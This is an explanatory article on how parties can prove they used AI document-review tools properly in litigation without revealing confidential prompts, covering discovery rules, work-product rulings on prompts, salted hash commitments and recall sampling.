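# How to verify the way an AI system was used without revealing the user's confidential strategy

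## The problem and the basic terms

Companies and governments sometimes have to convince an outsider that they used an AI system properly, even though revealing exactly how they used it would harm them. The outsider may be an opponent in a lawsuit, a regulator or a competitor. The secret may be the model's instructions, its input data or the model itself. Lawyers have mostly dealt with the problem through negotiated disclosure, random sampling and neutral experts. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have worked on proofs and processors that would let the outsider check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it.

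Suppose, for example, that customers sue a manufacturer over a price rise. They have a legal right to the company's relevant documents, and the company has about 200,000 that might qualify. Its lawyers use a language model to sort the documents instead of reading them all. They write the model a few pages of instructions (a prompt) explaining what the dispute is about, which executives and meetings matter, which product lines to ignore and how to treat borderline cases. The model compares each document with the prompt and marks it for handing over or holding back.

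LinkedIn did something close to this in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in the Northern District of California. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn disclosed in May 2026 that Relativity aiR, a commercial tool that runs on a large language model, would make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs objected to how little they could see of the process, not to the model making the decisions, and the court sided with LinkedIn. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes the order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. Peck is a retired magistrate judge who in 2012 wrote the first opinion approving an earlier generation of review software.

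### Why an assurance is too little and full disclosure too much

The customers in the example see only the documents they receive. If the prompt described the price rise too narrowly, or the model handled spreadsheets badly, they cannot tell that documents are missing. The company may be honest and still wrong about its own review. It also has a motive to miss documents, since the ones it misses include those that would hurt it. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party holds the data needed to measure how many responsive documents were missed. The *Schulte* plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's estimate of that figure, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production, which is hard to do from outside the company.

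For the company, disclosing the prompt would be nearly as bad as losing the argument, because it could reveal its lawyers' strategy. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) compares a detailed prompt to the protocol that lawyers write for human reviewers, which they normally keep to themselves. If the prompt tells the model to flag any mention of a dinner with a distributor in March, an opponent who reads it learns that the company's lawyers are worried about the dinner. US law largely shields lawyers' preparatory material as work product, but courts have yet to settle how far that covers prompts. Handing over all 200,000 documents would remove the need to see the prompt, but it would also expose privileged letters and much business information unrelated to the case.

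A court also cannot fully repair a disclosure afterwards. A party that releases a privileged document by mistake can demand its return. But Oard and Webber (2013), in their survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, cite research on hindsight bias suggesting that an opponent who has read the document may be unable to think about the case as before. Reading a user's prompt could have the same effect.

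### Provers and verifiers in three settings

The *prover* is the party that used the AI system and must show that the use met a standard. The *verifier* is the party it must convince. Much depends on what the verifier can force the prover to do, what happens to a prover that cheats, and whether they both trust a third party.

In a lawsuit the verifier is the opposing party, which cannot enforce its demands itself but can ask a judge to do so. If a party disobeys a discovery order, a federal court can treat disputed facts as established, strike parts of that party's case, dismiss the action, enter a default judgment or hold the party in contempt. The court's authority binds both sides, so a judge or a court-appointed expert can examine material that the opponent is not allowed to see.

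A regulator acting as verifier has power of its own. It decides whether to bring a case, which gives a company under investigation reason to answer questions that no court has ordered it to answer. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that advises such companies, reports that prosecutors often demand details of review protocols and ask probing questions about AI methods. If the company refuses, the dispute can still go before a judge. In *FTC v. Uber*, decided on July 2, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of what Uber was producing, and the court required Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, as Berman and colleagues recount. Because the regulator checking the process may also bring the case, whatever the company reveals to prove good conduct goes directly to its potential accuser.

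Rival AI laboratories, or rival states, have far fewer ways to check on each other or respond to cheating. Two laboratories in one country share a court system, but without a contract or a statute neither has a right to inspect the other. Two states may have no court that could compel either of them, and a state that catches the other cheating can do little more than publicize it, retaliate or leave the agreement. In *AI Verification*, an essay on checking international AI agreements, Harack (2026) explains that states guard their information because they fear others will exploit weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, while companies fear losing the insights that give them an edge.

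Harack adds that the verifier may have secrets too, a complication mostly absent from litigation. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that sees the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it while defeating its purpose. When there is no judge to rely on, the evidence alone has to persuade a suspicious reader. A lawyer's signed statement and a decent sample may be enough between two litigants in California, but they would provide very little assurance between two nuclear powers.

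### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. In federal courts, it follows the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, mainly *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. It is far from universal. Oard and Webber note that a party to a German lawsuit can demand only documents it can identify individually.

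A request under Rule 34 describes categories of documents "with reasonable particularity". A document that falls within the request is *responsive*, whether or not it matters at trial. The recipient normally has 30 days to respond in writing, and if it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything as a result. A request can cover any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense, but the effort required must be proportional to the needs of the case.

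The requesting party writes its request without having seen the files, and the producing party then searches its own files on its adversary's behalf. Oard and Webber call this an inherent asymmetry. The law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, and a court can punish a party for producing too little or for hiding the useful documents among many useless ones.

Rule 26(f) is meant to narrow the asymmetry by making the parties talk first. They must confer at least 21 days before the court's scheduling conference, try in good faith to agree on a discovery plan, and send the court a written report within 14 days of conferring. Lawyers call this the duty to *meet and confer*. The plan must include the parties' views on electronically stored information (ESI). A party's intention to use generative AI usually comes up at this stage or in negotiations over an ESI protocol, according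 to the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026).

An *ESI protocol* is the set of agreed or court-ordered rules for handling electronic material in a particular case. Protocols differ in how much they require parties to disclose. The interim order in *Schulte* required a party only to disclose that it intended to use review software to filter out non-responsive documents. A week after Judge Beeler signed the *Schulte* ruling, another magistrate judge in the same district entered a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had negotiated. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that this protocol requires disclosure of the identity and version of each AI model, any filtering before the documents reach the model, and every prompt. How much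 a verifier can learn about an AI review may therefore depend less on general law than on what its lawyers negotiated.

The other safeguard is the lawyer's signature. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. The lawyer does not have to certify that the response is "complete and correct", although the rule requires this for certain automatic disclosures, such as the list of witnesses a party may rely on. A lawyer can therefore sign honestly even if documents are missing. A lawyer who signs a certification that violates the rule faces sanctions unless there was substantial justification for it.

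Courts long accepted this because everyone understood that the lawyers had read the documents before signing. Bauer (2018) describes how judges deferred to a lawyer's professional judgment about manual review unless the opponent could show a deficiency, and how review software led to more emphasis on statistical checks from the start. Generative AI takes this shift further. ComplexDiscovery argues that when no human reads most of the documents, the reasonable inquiry consists of the design of the prompt, the sampling and the validation records. The material that shows the search was proper then also contains the lawyers' strategy.

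### Two ways for software to sort documents

In classic *technology-assisted review* (TAR), lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and a classifier (a program that learns to sort items into categories) uses those labels to predict the rest. In the simpler version, the lawyers label one set at the start, called the *seed set*. In the continuous version, the software keeps sending reviewers the documents it rates most likely to be responsive and updates itself after each decision they make.

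*Generative AI review* replaces the examples with written instructions. The lawyers test the prompt on a sample, revise it to fix errors, and then run it over the whole collection. Quinn Emanuel stresses that the model does not keep learning during that run, so the lawyers have to make corrections beforehand. The model also writes a reason for each decision. Relativity aiR supplies a relevance score, a rationale, and a counterargument to the model's conclusion.

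Commentators disagree to some extent about how new this is. Berman and colleagues argue that TAR puts documents in front of a lawyer, who makes the judgment, whereas generative AI can make it alone. ComplexDiscovery answers that parties have for years relied on a classifier's prediction to exclude documents that nobody had read. That seems right as far as it goes, and Judge Beeler readily called aiR "a form of technology-assisted review". For secrecy, though, the change is substantial. An opponent would have to reconstruct the lawyers' view of the case from the hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no labels used to train a classifier, whereas a prompt sets out that view in a few pages of ordinary English.

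A prompt has one advantage for the verifier over a continuously trained classifier, which changes with every label. The lawyers finish the prompt before the main run, so the company can commit to its wording without showing it to anyone.

### Locking a prompt in place: commitments

Rule 26(c) lets a judge order both parties to file information in sealed envelopes, to be opened as the court directs. A *commitment* is the digital version of the envelope, a short code that fixes a secret now so that somebody can check it later.

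The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, even a slight change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code except by guessing. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Its code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while its code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

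Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers finish their prompt, *p*, on March 2. They generate a random string of 256 bits, the *salt*, *r*, put it in front of the prompt and hash the two together:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ p)

The symbol ‖ means "followed by". They send *c* to the customers' lawyers the same day, keep *r* and *p* to themselves, and start the review. In September a dispute breaks out, and the judge asks to see the prompt in private. The company gives the judge *p* and *r*, and the judge's expert hashes them and checks whether the result matches the code from March. If the company had softened one sentence over the summer, the codes would differ. To hide the change, it would need another combination of salt and prompt with the same code. Finding any two texts that share a SHA-256 code takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best generic method, which is far beyond any existing computer.

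Without the salt, the code could reveal the prompt. The customers' lawyers know the parties, the products and the wording of their own requests, and they may know the template that the software vendor recommends. They could write a million plausible prompts, hash them all within seconds on an ordinary computer and look for a match. They couldn't guess a long, idiosyncratic prompt this way, but an opponent with a leaked draft could still confirm that it was the final version. With the salt, testing even one candidate would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. The salt therefore has to stay secret until the company opens the commitment. The company also needs a new salt each time, because otherwise anyone comparing the codes from two lawsuits could tell if it had used the same prompt in both.

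After March 2, the customers can use the code only to establish later that a particular text existed on that date and has not changed since. They cannot tell from it whether the prompt was fair, whether the company ever ran it, which model it used, or whether 50,000 awkward documents were missing from the collection. A dishonest company could also send codes for ten different prompts and later reveal whichever looked best, so the verifier should insist on a single code for each review, with a stated purpose. To prove that the prompt matches the code, the company must also show the prompt to somebody.

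Other techniques try to link the committed text to what the computer actually did, or to avoid revealing the text at all. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. For instance, it can show that a committed prompt and a particular model produced a particular output. *Attestation* is a processor's signed statement about which software it is running. *Recomputation* means running a recorded AI task again to see whether it gives the recorded output.

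## Deciding what must be proved and what may stay secret

A commitment can show that the manufacturer's prompt has not changed since March, but the customers want to know whether the company made a reasonable search. Nobody can check that directly, because "reasonable search" does not specify a model, a set of files or an acceptable error rate. The two sides need to replace it with claims specific enough to be true or false. A *result claim* is about what the review achieved, a *process claim* is about what the company did, and a *coverage claim* is about whether anything relevant is missing from the records the verifier can check.

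### What each claim proves and gives away

The manufacturer's result claim might be that the review found at least 75% of the responsive documents among the 200,000. The usual evidence is a random sample that people read to see how many responsive documents the model missed. The manufacturer can make this claim without mentioning the prompt. But the claim reveals roughly how many responsive documents exist, and customers who want to check the sample may need to see some documents that the manufacturer set aside, as in *FTC v. Uber*.

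A percentage also doesn't show which documents are missing. Suppose 20,000 of the documents are responsive and the model finds 15,000. Its recall is 75% whether the other 5,000 are routine price lists or include every email about the dinner in March.

A process claim might be that the company ran the prompt it committed to, unchanged, on a specific version of a model, over all 200,000 documents. The evidence could be the commitment together with the software's logs and a lawyer's sworn statement, or one of the technical proofs. In principle the company could prove all of this without showing any of the prompt, revealing only the model's identity, the dates and the number of documents.

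But even a perfect proof that a model ran on a particular prompt would not show that the prompt was fair. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. An expert witness defending 3M used ChatGPT to help write his report, and the article's title comes from one of his instructions. Proving that ChatGPT had run on exactly those words would not have made the report any more trustworthy.

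The coverage claim is that the 200,000 documents include everything they should, such as the mailboxes, chat channels and shared drives of the relevant employees. To support it, the company can supply an inventory of its sources, with file counts before and after each filter and a reason for each exclusion. But the inventory reveals which people and systems the company's lawyers think are important. It also can't rule out that the company omitted a source the customers have never heard of, such as a manager's private phone.

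A gap in coverage can also undermine the result claim. If the company left out 50,000 files containing another 10,000 responsive documents, it found 15,000 out of 30,000, and its true recall was 50%. A sample drawn only from the 200,000 would still give an estimated recall of about 75%.

### Proving that nothing forbidden happened

Some standards are bans, which depend heavily on what they cover. Courts often issue a *protective order* limiting how a party may use its opponent's confidential documents, and many of these orders now restrict AI tools. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, the order required written certification of certain safeguards before anyone submitted confidential files to such a tool. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave a workspace in Codex, an OpenAI program, access to a folder of Airbnb's files on his computer. He argued that he had uploaded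 nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The magistrate judge ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving the program access counted as submission, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

The argument might have been avoided if Tillman had been asked to prove something more exact: that every AI program able to open the files had the required safeguards, and that his list of those programs was complete. Contracts and account settings would be good evidence of the safeguards and would reveal nothing about his case. Completeness is much harder to prove, because an outsider cannot tell whether the list omits a private account.

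The protective order in *Morgan v. V2X*, an employment case in Colorado, specifies both a rule for using AI tools and the evidence a party must keep. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) explains that, under the order, a party may put confidential material into an AI tool only if a contract bars the provider from training on it or disclosing it to others, except to essential subcontractors bound by the same terms. The provider must also delete the material on request, and the party must keep written proof of these protections.

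Regulators may want a fuller account of how a company used AI. In a memorandum on December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the human instructions and decisions around its use of AI, and of what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memorandum does not create a new duty to keep records. But Blanche also asked prosecutors to assess whether a company can justify *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs. A company that chooses this arrangement to protect its secrets may have little evidence for a process claim. It can reduce this conflict by keeping its own copy of the records.

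### Sorting the records by how much they reveal

Once the parties have settled the claims, the prover can ask which records would support them and how much strategy each would expose. For a document review, the order from least to most revealing is roughly this:

| Record | What an opponent could learn | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the tool | Usually little about the case | Process |
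| Error rates | How well the review worked and where to challenge it | Result |
| Population searched | Which people, dates and systems the lawyers consider important | Coverage |
| The model's scores | Which documents look central or borderline | Result |
| The model's written reasons | Much of the prompt, applied to real documents | Whether the model followed the instructions |
| Final instructions | The lawyers' view of the case | Process, and whether the instructions were fair |
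| Drafts of the instructions | What the lawyers tried, corrected or abandoned | How carefully they tested the prompt |

A company could easily hand over the model's written reasons without realizing that they reveal its instructions. If the model explains that an email matters because it mentions the March dinner, the opponent learns one of the instructions without seeing the prompt, and a few hundred explanations could reveal most of the rest. Drafts of the prompt may be more sensitive than the final version. A deleted line about a second dinner would show the opponent a worry that the lawyers had decided to keep out of the review.

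### Prompts that lawyers write

US courts decide most of these questions under the *work-product doctrine*, which protects material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and it is now part of Rule 26(b)(3). *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery* (Borden, 2026) explains that the strength of the protection depends on the content. An opponent can obtain *fact work product* by showing a substantial need for it and undue hardship in getting the information another way, but can almost never obtain *opinion work product*, which contains a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions or legal theories.

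Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an early test of whether prompts must be disclosed. Authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached to their complaint some prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize their books, along with its answers. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs from the authors' testing, including those that did not support their claims.

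A magistrate judge treated the material as fact work product and ordered the authors to produce it. The authors had argued that OpenAI could run its own tests, but according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters Work Product Protections for Attorneys Use of Generative AI* (2025), the judge answered that nobody could replicate the authors' tests without their exact prompts and account settings. A verifier has reason to take that argument seriously, because an experiment that outsiders cannot repeat is hard to check.

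District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled the order in August 2024. She wrote that the prompts "were queries crafted by counsel and contain counsel's mental impressions" (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts*, 2026). She held that the account settings and unsuccessful tests were opinion work product too. The authors could therefore show their successful tests and withhold the unsuccessful ones from OpenAI, at least at that stage of the case.

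### Prompts that the parties write themselves

In February 2026, two federal courts considered AI prompts written by non-lawyers. The plaintiff in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, represented herself and used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that her former employer demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, finding that the request came after the discovery deadline and sought her private analysis, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*.

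A party loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The employer argued that the plaintiff had given up any protection by sharing the material with ChatGPT. Patti held that typing into an AI program was not such a disclosure because these programs are "tools, not persons" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI*, 2026).

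*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) reached the opposite result. Bradley Heppner, a business executive under investigation for fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude to write approximately 31 documents setting out possible defenses. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him. The judge held that they were not work product because his lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

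Heppner also claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. A person can lose the privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider. Rakoff rejected this claim too, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' material to third parties, including regulators. He added that the answer might arguably have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. A company whose lawyers write its review prompt is in a far better position than Heppner was, but an executive who tests the same documents in a personal account may be no better off.

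In March, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) followed *Warner* and held that a plaintiff representing himself could protect the work he did with AI. The judge still made him name any AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential information, because the employer needed the name to find out whether that information was at risk. He had argued that his choice of tool revealed his strategy, but he had the burden of showing how and did not. The judge allowed that naming a tool might reveal strategy in another case, but a party who wants to keep the name secret needs a specific reason.

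The judge also mentioned *Sporck v. Peil*, a 1985 appeals court decision that a lawyer's selection of certain documents from thousands was work product. A prover could use that decision to resist handing over a model's list of the most important documents. It would be less useful for withholding the list of sources searched, which the opponent needs to judge how much the search covered.

Courts continued to protect parties' own prompts in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas judge read the plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations privately and held that a non-lawyer's conversations could be work product even though the company had lawyers. He rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*. But he also ordered the company to hand over some pages that did not qualify and to disclose all the discovery material it had given to ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business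 Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). A day after the Texas ruling, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

A court can also reject a request because it is irrelevant. When Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the image-generation company Midjourney, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data about their use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or protected. All of these rulings came from trial courts, and Borden found no federal appeals court decision on the main questions as of the end of July 2026.

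### Prompts behind an expert's opinion

An expert witness can keep much less secret, because the court is being asked to rely on the expert's method. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group is suing over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant used OpenAI models to choose which of a very large set of Shell's documents she would read. Oreskes testified that they used the AI "as a sieve".

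Shell asked for the prompts. The group answered that the prompts were only search terms, which it had already disclosed, and that the two sides had agreed not to demand each other's expert notes. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected both arguments, holding that the filtering was part of the expert's method and that the agreement did not clearly cover prompts.

In *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence*, a podcast on discovery law, Twigger explains that a list of search terms would leave out the instruction telling the model what to do with each term, which the team may revise after seeing the results. The model also ranks documents by its own estimate of their relevance, so different wording can change which documents the expert sees.

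Shell's lawyer also argued that if the model had filtered out documents that contradicted Oreskes's opinion, she would never have had the chance to consider them. The group replied that the rules require an expert to disclose what she considered, not what she could have considered.

District Judge Vernon Oliver paused the order while he reviewed it, then upheld it in full in November 2026. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added a second reason: prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which Rule 26 requires her report to disclose. The group has until December 18 to comply.

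The group may have little to hand over, because its team did not keep a complete record. Farrish had allowed for this by requiring the group to search diligently and, if it found nothing, to say so under oath. The group would face sanctions if that answer proved false. This gives Shell some reassurance about the group's honesty but no way to check the filtering.

### Is a review prompt a manual or a list of search terms?

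The prompts in *Tremblay* were part of an investigation of the other side's product, whereas the manufacturer uses its review prompt to carry out a duty it owes to the customers. *Tremblay* therefore does not settle how much protection the review prompt deserves. *Schulte* did not require LinkedIn to reveal its instructions, while the parties in *Cerebras* agreed to disclose theirs.

Cristin Traylor also likened a prompt to the manual for human reviewers, as Berman and colleagues do, and used the comparison to argue for secrecy in an interview at the annual conference of Relativity, the company behind aiR. "No one ever asks for your review protocol when you're training humans," Traylor said, according to Today's General Counsel's *How GenAI Is Reshaping Legal Discovery* (2026). On this view, the producing party should prove a result claim by sharing its performance figures and validation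 results, and should keep the prompt to itself.

Supporters of disclosure, by contrast, compare prompts to search terms, which parties often disclose and negotiate because they determine which documents the opponent receives. Twigger notes that courts have allowed discovery of search terms, sampling protocols and coding instructions for years, and sees prompts as the next step. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026) reports that Shell made a broader version of this argument when it told the court that AI deserves no "special, unwritten discovery rules".

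Both comparisons are partly right. A prompt reads like a manual and may contain the same candid remarks about the case. But a human reviewer can notice that a manual is too narrow and ask about it, whereas a model may apply a bad instruction to 200,000 documents without anyone noticing. In that respect a prompt works more like a search term. The customers' strongest reason for seeing it is to check whether it defines responsiveness too narrowly, and they don't need the lawyers' comments on the March dinner for that. Lawyers who expect a dispute could write the definitions separately from the strategic guidance, so that they can disclose only the definitions. They would have to prove that the model received both parts, and the customers would still have reason to worry that the secret part narrowed the definitions.

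### Losing protection by relying on the prompt

A party can also give up its protection by using the secret as evidence. Under this rule, which courts call *at-issue waiver*, a party that relies on protected material to prove a claim cannot then stop the opponent from testing it.

The scope of the waiver depends on what the party relied on. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* put some of their prompts in the complaint and lost protection for those prompts, but not for the rest of their testing. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) quotes Judge Martínez-Olguín's explanation that an opponent can obtain opinion work product through waiver only if the lawyer's mental impressions are at issue and the need for the material is "compelling".

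Music publishers lost more in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in 2025. They planned to call witnesses to testify that their prompts were the kind "anyone could do" and that Claude had responded with infringing text. Borden explains that this put at issue the investigation they conducted after filing the lawsuit. Anthropic was entitled to see whether the witnesses had tried many other prompts without success, so the court ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs that their investigators and client witnesses had used, including failures and prompts that lawyers had written for them. The publishers could still withhold prompts that the lawyers had kept to themselves, and the court found that they had not waived protection for their investigation before the lawsuit.

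The manufacturer could run into the same problem, although *Concord* was not about document review. If its lawyers tell the judge that the search was reasonable because the prompt covered every discussion of prices, the customers can fairly ask to read the prompt. If the lawyers instead rely on a measured recall of 75%, the customers have good reason to ask how the company drew and labelled its sample, but they have a weaker claim to the prompt.

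## Negotiating how much of an AI review to disclose

If the manufacturer relies on its measured recall, the customers will want to see the figure and how the company arrived at it, but they have no automatic right to either. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, points out that the federal rules on discovery do not mention prompts, validation methods or elusion rates. What the customers learn therefore depends largely on what the two sides agree before the review starts, as the *Schulte* and *Cerebras* orders show.

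### What LinkedIn offered and what the plaintiffs wanted

In 2023, the parties in *Schulte* negotiated an interim order on electronically stored information that required only notice that a party would use technology-assisted review. They never tried to amend it to cover generative AI, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

LinkedIn gave that notice on May 15, 2026, along with 25 search strings (combinations of keywords) that it would use to narrow the files before running the model on them. According to ComplexDiscovery, LinkedIn described the model's final decisions and the human sampling only after the plaintiffs asked for more detail on May 23. It also said then that it had used no training set.

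The plaintiffs wanted much more. Favro's *"Search, Forward" with AI* quotes eight demands from the parties' June 23 letter to the court. The first two were for LinkedIn's estimates of recall, precision and elusion with their margins of error, the proportion of responsive documents in the collection, and the sample size behind the estimates.

Most of the other demands were about ways those statistics could mislead. The plaintiffs asked whether LinkedIn had counted borderline documents as relevant when it tested the tool, and whether the people labelling the test sample could see the model's answers, which might have swayed them. They asked how many people did the checking, how often those people reversed a decision, and what happened to files the tool could not analyze. They also wanted separate results each time LinkedIn added a new source, such as Slack, because Relativity advises in its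 own guidance that a changed collection may need a new test.

The plaintiffs asked only for information about how well the review had worked and how carefully LinkedIn had tested it. They did not ask for the prompt, so LinkedIn could probably have answered without revealing much about its lawyers' view of the case.

### Filtering with search terms before the model runs

The plaintiffs also objected to the search strings themselves. LinkedIn ran them first, a step lawyers call *pre-culling*, and the model reviewed only the 204,444 documents that matched. A document therefore had to pass both the search and the model's review to reach the plaintiffs.

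Suppose the manufacturer's executives called the price rise "Project Maple" in their messages. A search for "price" near "increase" would exclude those messages before they reached the model, which might have identified what Project Maple was. The recall rates of the two filters also multiply. If the search terms catch 80% of the responsive documents and the model finds 75% of those, the company finds 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the total, but it could still truthfully report that the model had a recall of 75%.

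Magistrate Judge Beeler refused the *Schulte* plaintiffs' request to ban the pre-culling and make LinkedIn run the model over the complete files of all 19 *custodians*, the people whose files it was searching. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her explanation that the plaintiffs' concern "might be warranted" if they had shown that the strings were too narrow. They had not shown this, and they had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the strings in May.

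The cost also counted against the plaintiffs. Two custodians had about 800 gigabytes of files, and all 19 together had several terabytes. Judge Beeler noted that LinkedIn would have to pay for processing, hosting and human review as well as for the model. She also relied on decisions from 2013 and 2020 that had allowed parties to apply search terms before using older kinds of TAR. However, she ordered the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return to court if they wanted specific changes. ComplexDiscovery found no sign of a further order by early August.

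Some requesting parties argue that larger searches should be considered reasonable because AI makes them cheaper. Holland & Knight replies that companies use AI "to reduce discovery costs, not to expand its scope". ComplexDiscovery observes that Judge Beeler weighed particular volumes of data and particular evidence, and left open whether falling costs could change the result.

The plaintiffs had identified a real risk but asked for a very expensive remedy. A random sample of the documents that the strings discarded could have shown whether the strings were too narrow, at a small fraction of the cost of reviewing everything. The *Cerebras* parties agreed to a similar check. Twigger explains that, under their protocol, a party that wants to combine two filters must tell the other side beforehand, discuss it with them, and compare the number of matches with and without the combination. It must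 also let the other side sample the documents that the combination excludes.

### Discovery on discovery

Judge Beeler gave two reasons for refusing to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human reviewers. The first was that LinkedIn had given the notice the interim ESI order required and had answered follow-up questions.

Her second reason was the general rule against *discovery on discovery*, which means using discovery to investigate how the other side searched for documents instead of investigating the facts of the case. Quoting a 2024 decision in *Taylor v. Google*, she wrote that such requests are usually irrelevant to the merits and "rarely proportional to the needs of a case". A party can overcome the rule by showing a "specific deficiency" in what the other side produced, but "mere speculation" is not enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs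 identified was the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, which she held did not justify an audit on its own.

However, the best evidence of a deficiency may be in the figures that the rule lets the producing party withhold. If the manufacturer estimates from its own sample that its model missed 5,000 responsive documents, that estimate would be a strong reason for disclosure, but the customers can't cite it until they have seen it.

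They can also look for gaps by comparing the production with other sources, checking for missing custodians and recording missing email threads, as ComplexDiscovery suggests. In the manufacturer's case, the customers could subpoena the distributor who attended the March dinner. If the distributor has an email from an executive that the manufacturer never produced, the customers have found a specific gap. An executive's reply that turned up without the message it answered would be another.

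This only works for documents that left some trace elsewhere. Suppose the model missed a memo that one executive wrote and never sent. No other source would reveal it, and nothing in the production would refer to it. A random sample of the rejected documents could include that memo, though, so the company's elusion estimate would allow for documents like it. The rule is therefore most harmful when the missing documents are internal, and those may well be the most important in an antitrust case.

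### The argument for trusting the producing party

Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), lawyers at Paul, Weiss, defend the court's approach in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. They argue that a responding party generally knows best how to search its own data, and that courts should not second-guess its choices without concrete evidence of failure. Judge Beeler cited a similar principle from the Sedona Principles, a widely used set of guidelines on electronic discovery, but in a separate dispute about text messages.

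The argument against disclosure is partly about cost. A company that discloses an elusion rate may next have to defend the size of the sample, then the labels on individual documents, then the qualifications of the people who labelled them. None of this helps decide whether the company fixed prices. If every party could demand these details without giving a reason, lawyers could do so just to wear down an opponent. The argument also relies on the lawyer's certification under Rule 26(g), which is backed by the threat of sanctions.

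These points are stronger against some demands than others. Running a model over several terabytes is expensive, but reporting an elusion estimate costs very little if the company already has one. A company that checks samples from its rejected documents, as LinkedIn said it would, has at least some of the data it needs to calculate one. A company that knows its own files can choose sensible search terms, but it can't work out from that knowledge how many documents the model missed, and its certification can be honest but wrong.

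A better reason for refusing is that disclosure could lead to endless follow-up disputes. Parties can deal with this by agreeing on a short, fixed list of figures, which is much easier before the review than once a dispute has started.

### An older disagreement about transparency

Judges already disagreed about how much to disclose when the review software was a classifier. In his 2012 opinion approving technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Peck told lawyers they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". He also treated transparency as an answer to concerns about the technology's "black box", as Berman and colleagues note.

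In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was by then "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. But where the parties did not agree on transparency, he wrote, "the decisions are split". Another judge in the same court found the same split in 2017.

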